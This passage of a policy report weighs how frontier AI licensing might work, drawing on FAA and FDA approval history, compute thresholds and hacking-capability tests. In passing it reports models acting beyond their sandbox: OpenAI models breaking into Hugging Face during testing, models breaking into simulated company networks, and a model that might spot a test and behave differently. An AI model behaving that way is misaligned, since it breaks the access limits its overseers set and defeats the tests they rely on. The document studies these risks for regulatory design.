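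Lawmakers could also make assessors liable for careless work. Four technology and business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, have argued that AI auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. Unlimited liability would probably drive nonprofits out, since none could pay for a $1 billion disaster. If liability were capped at ten times the annual fee, Larkfield's assessor would risk losing $20 million to keep the $10 million it might hope to gain by being lenient. The cap would deter it only if it thought it had more than a 50% chance of having to pay. Catastrophes alone are too rare to make the chance that high, so the regulator would have to repeat some of the assessor's tests and penalize it for what it missed.

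## How licensing standards held up for aircraft and medicines

A regulator that assigns and pays AI evaluators can protect them from pressure by developers, but developers may try to influence the regulator instead. This would be regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, which covers any process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms".

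The most visible way for a firm to weaken a licensing standard is to lobby over the rule, for instance by persuading lawmakers to drop a test that its product would fail. A firm can also control what the regulator knows, perhaps by describing a risky new feature as a minor update. Some regulators depend on firms for staff to carry out checks, or for fees to pay salaries. Officials may also hope for a job at a firm they oversee.

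*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture doesn't require bribery, and warns that groups outside the regulated industry could also seek to influence an AI regulator. Lawyers, media companies, universities and others might want the regulator to protect them because AI threatens their income. *Law Proofing the Future* considers capture more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than officials do. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

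Aircraft makers and drug companies have needed government approval for decades, so their history is probably the best evidence on how well a licensing standard holds up.

### How the FAA approves an airliner

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes the three kinds of approval a new American airliner needs from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA grants a type certificate for the design after reviewing engineering data, inspections and tests. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build the airplane in quantity. Each finished airplane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The type certificate is like approval of an AI model, while the production certificate is closer to a license for the developer.

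A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Parts the change doesn't affect can often stay under older rules.

The FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a Boeing design comply with federal rules. Most aviation authorities delegate work this way because it gives them expertise they would otherwise lack, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. In October 2018, Congress passed a law telling the FAA to reduce certification delays, partly by making full use of its power to delegate.

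### How the 737 MAX's software passed

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the MAX as similar to the previous 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

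The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how MCAS got through:

1. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them reported it to the agency.
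2. In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Calling it new, they feared, might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.
3. In 2015, an employee with the same role asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still delivered the airplane with MCAS relying on one sensor.
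4. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the airplane's tail surfaces at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
5. In June 2016, after a test flight, an employee who acted for the FAA raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing dismissed them, and the FAA never heard about them.
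6. In March 2017, the FAA certified the airplane.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

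### Whether the FAA was a captured regulator

The House committee's Democratic staff called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". They cited cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, including one about lightning protection. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

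The committee's leading Republicans read the evidence differently. They said in a statement published by AJOT, a transport trade journal, that the FAA had followed its certification process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined. The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but concluded that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS and that Boeing's arrangements didn't give the employees acting for the FAA enough independence.

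These accounts are compatible because a regulator can apply every rule correctly to a system it has misunderstood, so Boeing didn't need to persuade anyone to relax a rule. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes that made MCAS more powerful.

Some failures arose inside the FAA rather than from Boeing's silence. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew the range of MCAS had increased, but that the FAA representative who approved the changes told investigators nobody had passed this on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had little experience with key technical parts of the MAX. An understaffed agency can make such mistakes without trying to please a company. The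 MAX is therefore clearer evidence of the dangers of depending on a firm's information and staff than of an agency deliberately serving a firm.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a regulator can delegate a great deal of its work to a firm's employees without compromising safety, if it stays closely involved. Aviation's record of about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years gives this view some support. But the regulator needs enough expertise to notice what those employees have left out.

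### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The summary in the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Division V* has provisions against each form of capture except dependence on fees:

| How a firm can gain influence | What the 2020 law changed |
|---|---|
| Lobbying over rules and goals | An advisory panel friendly to industry lost its power to set performance goals for FAA certification staff |
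| Controlling information | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move flight controls without a pilot's command |
| Supplying the staff who check | The FAA approves and can remove the employees who act for it, and supervisors who harass them face fines |
| Offering jobs | New FAA staff can't oversee a former employer for one year; certification staff who leave can't represent a company they oversaw before the FAA for two |

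The law also bans rebates tied to pilot training, like the one Boeing offered Southwest, and ends bonuses for FAA staff who meet manufacturers' schedules. The FAA can't delegate checks on critical features such as flight controls until it has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. Such assumptions were central to the MAX case, because Boeing's design relied on pilots reacting much faster than its own test pilot had.

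The penalty for hiding safety-critical information is at most $1 million, while Boeing stood to lose $200 million or more on the Southwest contract. Criminal charges can add much more. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

Reform has been slow. In February 2021, the inspector general wrote that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes several later steps, including a 2022 policy that lets the employees acting for the agency speak freely to its officials at any time. The inspector general's website still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changed designs. Fatal design failures are so rare that several years without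 one can't prove the reform worked.

### How the FDA approves a medicine

American drug approval also grew out of disasters. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, after testing it for flavor, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval, describes how Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required evidence that drugs work.

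Before anyone takes an experimental drug, the company must now submit its plan for the first human trial to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop it. Before the largest trials, the company and the agency usually discuss how many patients to enroll, which outcome will count as success and how to analyze the results. Settling this in advance makes it harder for a company whose drug fails to lower blood pressure, for example, to claim afterward that the trial was testing for better sleep.

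When the company applies for approval, it gives the FDA individual patients' results as well as its own summary, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. Reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks, given how serious the disease is and which treatments already exist, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*. They may also consult a committee of outside experts. If the evidence isn't good enough, the FDA can refuse approval or ask for another trial, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime.

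Drug companies run their own trials, so they can still hide bad results, but they have to hide them from government reviewers who have seen the trial plan and hold the data. In aircraft certification, Boeing's own employees did much of the reviewing, and the FAA often saw only what those employees passed on.

### Fees, deadlines and faster approval

The FDA depends heavily on drug companies for money. Since 1992, they have paid fees to fund its reviews, and in fiscal 2025 the fees covered more than 70 percent of its budget for human drugs. Congress has to renew the fee system every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates privately with the industry over how to use the money, as *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* describes. The agency meets separately with patient groups and others.

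The fees a drug company pays the FDA differ from what a developer pays an AI evaluator of its choice. The drug company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient US regulator. The industry as a whole has more influence than a single company, because the FDA would struggle to pay its reviewers if Congress didn't renew the fees.

Fees have probably made drug approval faster. A review for emergency physicians, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, gives a median approval time of 29 months in 1987 and 17 months within two years of the fees' introduction. Some of that drop may have preceded the fees. The share of new drugs that companies launched first in the United States rose from 2 or 3 percent in the 1980s to 60 percent in 1998. *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs* treats the American fees as a success that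 China could learn from, since they pay for the staff and systems that fast reviews need. The FDA charged about $4 million per application in fiscal 2024, against roughly $83,000 in China.

The share of applications that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000, which might mean that reviewers became more lenient or that companies learned to submit better applications. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that the fee laws have led the agency and industry to cooperate more, which can help reviewers catch a badly designed trial early but can also make it harder to refuse a company after years of meetings.

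In return for the fees, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline can weaken a standard without anyone changing its wording. The same could happen in AI licensing if regulators set short deadlines, which are otherwise a good answer to worries about delay.

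Accelerated approval lets the FDA accept a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumor, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company is supposed to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Many patients with a fatal disease would accept that uncertainty. More than one in ten new approvals since 1992 have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, and over half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used some special designation or faster route.

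The best-known failure is probably aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it reduced deposits in the brain, although the agency's expert committee had not recommended approval. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. Still, Congress openly created or endorsed most of these routes to faster approval, and many patients campaigned for them, so they weren't simply concessions the industry extracted from a weak regulator.

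The FDA seems to have a better record than the FAA on control of information, and a more mixed one on dependence. Drug companies have gained speed and flexibility, but they still can't sell a new drug until government reviewers examine the evidence.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

Carpenter, who has also written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the agency's model would suit frontier AI poorly. They define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government license that depends at least partly on the results.

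Besides the undefined product and the unknown probabilities, they point out that AI risks can spread to people who have never used the model, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it. Responsibility is also divided, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third connect it to a hospital's records.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out requiring approval later, because they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems. This supports developing the tests first, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

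### What carries over to AI

Several of the FDA's protections would work for AI with little change. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could file its test plan before training Kestrel and state which results would stop a release. It couldn't then drop the hacking test after Kestrel broke into the simulated network. The regulator could also demand the full logs of each test rather than a summary, and employ people who can read them.

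When an airplane has a new feature that no existing standard covers, the FAA can write "special conditions" for it, which set criteria meant to make the airplane as safe as the ordinary rules would. An AI regulator could do the same for a model with an unfamiliar ability, but it would have no ordinary rules to use as a baseline.

The lack of a settled trial method is a much harder problem. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Larkfield could run Kestrel 3,000 times without an escape and do the same calculation, but the result would mean little if the tests didn't resemble real use, or if Kestrel could recognize a test and behave differently. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 escapes a day for a model that performs a million tasks daily. Most AI safety tests are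 also substitute measures, like tumor shrinkage in a drug trial, and no later trial can safely confirm what they predict about a catastrophe.

AI products also change more after approval. A tablet keeps the same active ingredient for decades, whereas Larkfield might update Kestrel every month, or give it access to email and payments without altering its weights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review of the 737 MAX found that the FAA's process handled separate changes well but missed their combined effects, and its members wanted the FAA to judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. An AI regulator that examined only the latest update could also miss combined effects.

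An AI model can cause harm before its release. An untested drug in a laboratory freezer endangers very few people, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. There is precedent for requiring permission early, since the FDA controls human trials long before a drug is sold. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorize training for any model above a high compute threshold, after checking the developer's security and its forecast of the model's abilities. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets them.

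*Certified Safe* bases its approach to licensing mainly on the FAA's process, which it calls "remarkably successful" because American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 to 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The FAA's process is still a reasonable starting point for AI, but the regulator would need a way to find out about a system like MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, without relying on the developer's employees to mention it.

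## Which threshold reaches the right developers

Every new airliner design and every new medicine needs approval in the United States, so regulators there don't first have to decide which ones are dangerous enough to examine. Most AI models are harmless. An AI licensing law has to pick out the few that aren't, ideally before anyone has built them, and lawmakers have tried several ways of doing it:

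| Law or proposal | What triggers the main duties | When a developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Before training, unless the Commission decides later |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Before training |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 10^26 FLOP, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Before training |
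| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Capabilities at or near the frontier | Only by forecast until the model exists |
| China's filing rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Before launch, but with no number to check |

A threshold can miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one. An inaccurate threshold does more damage under a licensing law than under a disclosure law, because the developer of a harmless model has to stop and wait for permission instead of just filing some paperwork.

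### The argument over compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Unlike test results and user numbers, it is known before training starts. It is also hard to cut, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

Outsiders can, in principle, check a developer's compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can confirm the total without seeing the model or its training data. In practice, existing laws rely on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

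A compute threshold spares small firms because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in rented chips, and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. This protection weakens over time because the computing that a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. After a little over six years, the $70 million run would cost less than $9 million.

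The weak point of a compute threshold is the link between compute and danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these steps is certain, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks the proxy is too crude to use this way, and calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because parameters aren't compute, and a developer can spend a great deal of compute on a small model by training it on more data. (Hooker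 headed a research group at Cohere, which develops language models and makes a similar case in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*.)

Hooker is more convincing in pointing out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Advocates of international AI agreements don't agree on a threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals whose thresholds for licensing or monitoring training range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

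Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, such as a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine several measures of performance into a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would end up in, say, the top 5 percent. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might also no longer be covered because other models had overtaken it, even though it was no safer.

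### How a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

The true rate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gathers several estimates. One is 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Another is about 2.7-fold a year, based on the compute used to train 231 language models between 2012 and 2023.

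Both may be too low for current models, because neither fully captures gains from the later stages of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho tries to include them and guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) The choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

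| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, three years later |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (Epoch AI's low end) | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3.2-fold (*Efficiency vs Capability*) | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^23 FLOP |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI's high end) | 8 × 10^20 FLOP |

A hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could finish a 10^23 FLOP training run in under 12 days at full speed. The run would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Thousands of organizations could afford that, and neither the EU's threshold nor California's would cover them.

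Ho warns that the evidence is poor. Some improvements also save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind most language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, small developers benefit less than the headline rate suggests. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much higher rate for developers who match an ability that somebody else has already reached, and these are the developers a fixed threshold is most likely to miss.

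The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and that some runs have likely already passed 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. Newer models that match the abilities of today's best using less compute would still fall below a fixed threshold.

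Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall as models need less compute to reach that capability. It should rise as the most advanced models use more compute if the aim is to watch those models for dangers nobody has seen yet. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving the threshold in each direction. A law with both aims probably needs two thresholds.

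Lowering the threshold works only for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that dangerous models may eventually need so little compute that people can train them on small, unmonitored clusters or even a single consumer chip. Long before then, the lowered threshold would require many university laboratories to get licenses.

### What the count leaves out

Training compute doesn't include inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a user. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it uses more inference compute to work through a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold could therefore become as powerful as models above it. Regulators could add inference to the count, but the total would then depend on how customers used the model, which the developer can't know before training.

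Newer models don't always use more training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also saves compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. The EU doesn't count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could use this rule to keep a model of nearly equal capability below 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission could still classify the model by its benchmark results.

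Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four such techniques and suggest a numerical correction for each:

| Technique | Suggested correction |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model that is just below the threshold | Count the fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Assume that it saved up to 10 times the compute |
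| Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again | Assume that it saved 20 to 76 percent |
| Using much more compute at inference | Assume that 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times more training |

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, distills Kestrel, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, into a smaller model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of California's threshold. If the state assumed the full tenfold saving, it would count the smaller model as 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold.

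Pistillo and Villalobos were writing partly about President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. California and the EU both count a developer's own fine-tuning, so they have largely closed the first loophole. The other corrections are much rougher. They come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, and Larkfield could reasonably argue that its own distillation saved only threefold. To settle the argument, the regulator would have to test the smaller model's capabilities, so it might as well test them from the start.

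### Testing for the danger itself

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The network has stronger security than an earlier one, and the testers didn't plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through.

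The test conditions favored the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But testing without safeguards makes sense for a licensing trigger, because somebody who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

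A law triggered by such a result would have to specify who runs the test. A government institute ran this one, and a private firm, Irregular, had tested GPT-6 Astra in September. But most developers test their own models first, and a law that applied only after a bad result would give them a reason not to test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls such incentives "quite perverse", since the public relies heavily on developers to find these dangers. Larkfield could stay outside the law by never testing whether Kestrel can hack. To prevent this, the law has to require the test, so it needs some other trigger to determine which developers must have their models tested.

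Timing is a bigger problem for a license to train. Epoch AI had published benchmark scores for GPT-6 Astra by September 16, almost eleven weeks before the institute's announcement. Quicker testing would help a regulator that licenses releases, but a regulator that licenses training would have to decide before there is a model to test.

The regulator could use test results from a developer's previous model to decide whether the developer needs a license to train the next one. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, so a rule based on that result would have let OpenAI start training GPT-6 Astra without a license. Tests with graded scores give more warning. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent of the "hard" challenges in one set, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have required OpenAI to get a license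 before training GPT-6 Astra.

Picking 10 percent is easy with hindsight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety, and recent progress suggests that the margin would have to be wide. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier and easier network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Within eight months, two models were completing the harder network every time. A wide margin would also require licenses for some models whose successors turned out to be harmless, and a company training its first large model has no previous results to use.

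### Regulating the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball, who later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan propose avoiding these problems by regulating large developers instead of particular models. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It can apply before a model is trained and doesn't depend on which techniques developers use. It would also cover a laboratory with no revenue, which is exempt from California's heaviest duties.

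Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from the company. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or two models that are fairly safe apart might be dangerous together. Measuring a single model would not reveal these risks. Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. They suggest that developers could disclose new dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, and report major decisions in between, whether or not they call the model new.

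They compare this with banking, where American law often sets duties by the size of the institution because financial products change quickly. Drug regulators examine individual products, but a drug doesn't become riskier after sale because of something its maker does, whereas a hosted AI model can become riskier after release if the developer weakens its safeguards or lets an attacker into its systems.

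*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expresses more doubt about thresholds based on characteristics of the developer. It cites DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built highly influential models. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by ordinary measures such as headcount. A threshold based on company size could also cover an insurer with 50,000 staff that is only experimenting with a chatbot.

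A trigger based on AI research spending would address the point about the insurer but not the one about DeepSeek. It would also miss Larkfield, even though Kestrel can break into a company network, unless the company spent most of its AI money in one year. Larkfield has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years, and the average of $500 million a year falls below the sample trigger. Congress could lower the figure, but any rule based on spending will favor developers that reach a dangerous capability cheaply.

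Companies might also split their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, fairly convincingly, that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Arguments over what counts as AI research may cause more trouble, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition depends partly on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad, humanlike abilities, and a company's lawyers could argue about that for a long time.

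They concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. If compute needs fall at the rate Epoch AI considers its best guess, that could happen within a few years.

### Compute first, tests second

Most researchers who defend compute thresholds want them to play a limited role. Koessler and colleagues, Heim and Koessler, and the California report all favor using compute, if at all, as a first filter. Models above the threshold get tested, and the results determine what the developer has to do next. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no such risk. Many start-ups couldn't afford these tests, though large companies could.

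Heim and Koessler argue that, as a general rule, cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point. If a threshold only requires registration, a mistake means some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. A rule that stops companies from releasing models needs better evidence.

In the first of the two stages, Larkfield might have to notify the regulator, protect the weights against theft and agree to a set of tests, because its plan to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP crosses the compute threshold. When Kestrel breaks into the simulated network, Larkfield needs a license to release it. If Kestrel had shown no dangerous abilities, Larkfield could have released it without a license and relaxed the extra security. The EU's system already resembles the first stage, and lets a developer use test results to argue for an exemption.

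This works well for a license to release a model. A license to train has to rest on the first stage alone, when the only evidence about the new model is crude. Heim and Koessler are more willing to attach heavy duties to a compute threshold if it is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. A training license could therefore apply only to runs larger than any so far, and to developers whose last model came close to a dangerous result. That would miss some dangerous runs but rarely delay a harmless one.

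A regulator also needs to check the models that fall below the threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy used an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9. Building such a test takes experts, but repeating it is cheap, so the regulator could run it on a sample of these models every few months. If one passed, the regulator would know that the threshold was too high. Testing for biological weapons capabilities would be harder, because a good test may need specialists or laboratory work.

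### Models from other countries

Even a well-chosen threshold does little about developers the government can't reach. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that American companies of all sizes are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The House chairmen's report, published in November, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

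The state laws cover any developer whose models are available to local users, including one in China, but a fine is little threat to a developer with no American staff or assets. A compute threshold wouldn't reach an American company that downloads such a developer's model, because the company didn't train the model and adapting it takes too little compute. A threshold based on AI research spending would also miss the company if the model was free.

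The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps in closed models' hacking ability as quickly.

Congress could regulate the users of foreign models instead of the developers. The House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The government could enforce this much more easily than a license for a developer in Hangzhou, because it knows who its contractors are. The restriction would protect federal work and infrastructure from hidden flaws in the models, but a criminal could still download the same models and use them in an attack.

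In theory, stricter rules on who may possess powerful models would reach criminals. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

A domestic license could help with that by giving defenders more time. If the gap stayed at four months, refusing to let Larkfield sell Kestrel would keep Kestrel's hacking ability from the public for about that long. During those months, Larkfield could let power companies and hospitals use Kestrel under supervision to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks.

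## What a certificate should test and who should set the standard

A company that crosses the threshold needs to know what it must show to get permission, and who decides whether it has shown enough. The main laws, bills and approval systems differ widely on both points:

| | What the company must show | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Its controls work as intended | The companies | An auditor the company hires | No outsider |
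| EU AI Act | It has tested the model, reduced the risks and secured the weights | EU lawmakers, in general terms; the developer sets its own risk limit | The AI Office | The Commission, by ordering a model off the market |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | It follows its published framework | The developer | State officials and, in Illinois from 2028, a hired auditor | Nobody |
| China's filing rules | Its service reaches the pass marks | State standards bodies, with help from companies | The company, then the regulator | The regulator |
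| MONITOR Act | Its model passes an evaluation | A Commerce Department regulator | Private verification organizations | The regulator |
| SAFE AI draft | Its model meets federal safety standards | The government | Government staff inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | It follows its own framework | The developer | Private verification organizations | The government, by order |
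| Risk Evaluation Act | It has taken part in federal tests | Nobody sets a pass mark | The Energy Department | Nobody, if the company cooperates |
| US aircraft approval | Its design meets the safety rules | The FAA | The FAA and the manufacturer's own staff | The FAA |
| US drug approval | Its drug is safe and works | Congress and the FDA | FDA reviewers | The FDA |

The public authorities that can refuse permission for aircraft and medicines also control the standard. The same is broadly true of AI in China, and would be under the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft. In the other AI cases, either the developer writes much of its own standard or there is no pass mark.

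Risk assessment and incident reporting are the most common requirements for AI developers. Both appear in the European and state laws, the FRONTIER Act, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 licensing framework. Other requirements are rare. Only China limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, and only the White House accord calls for a board committee.

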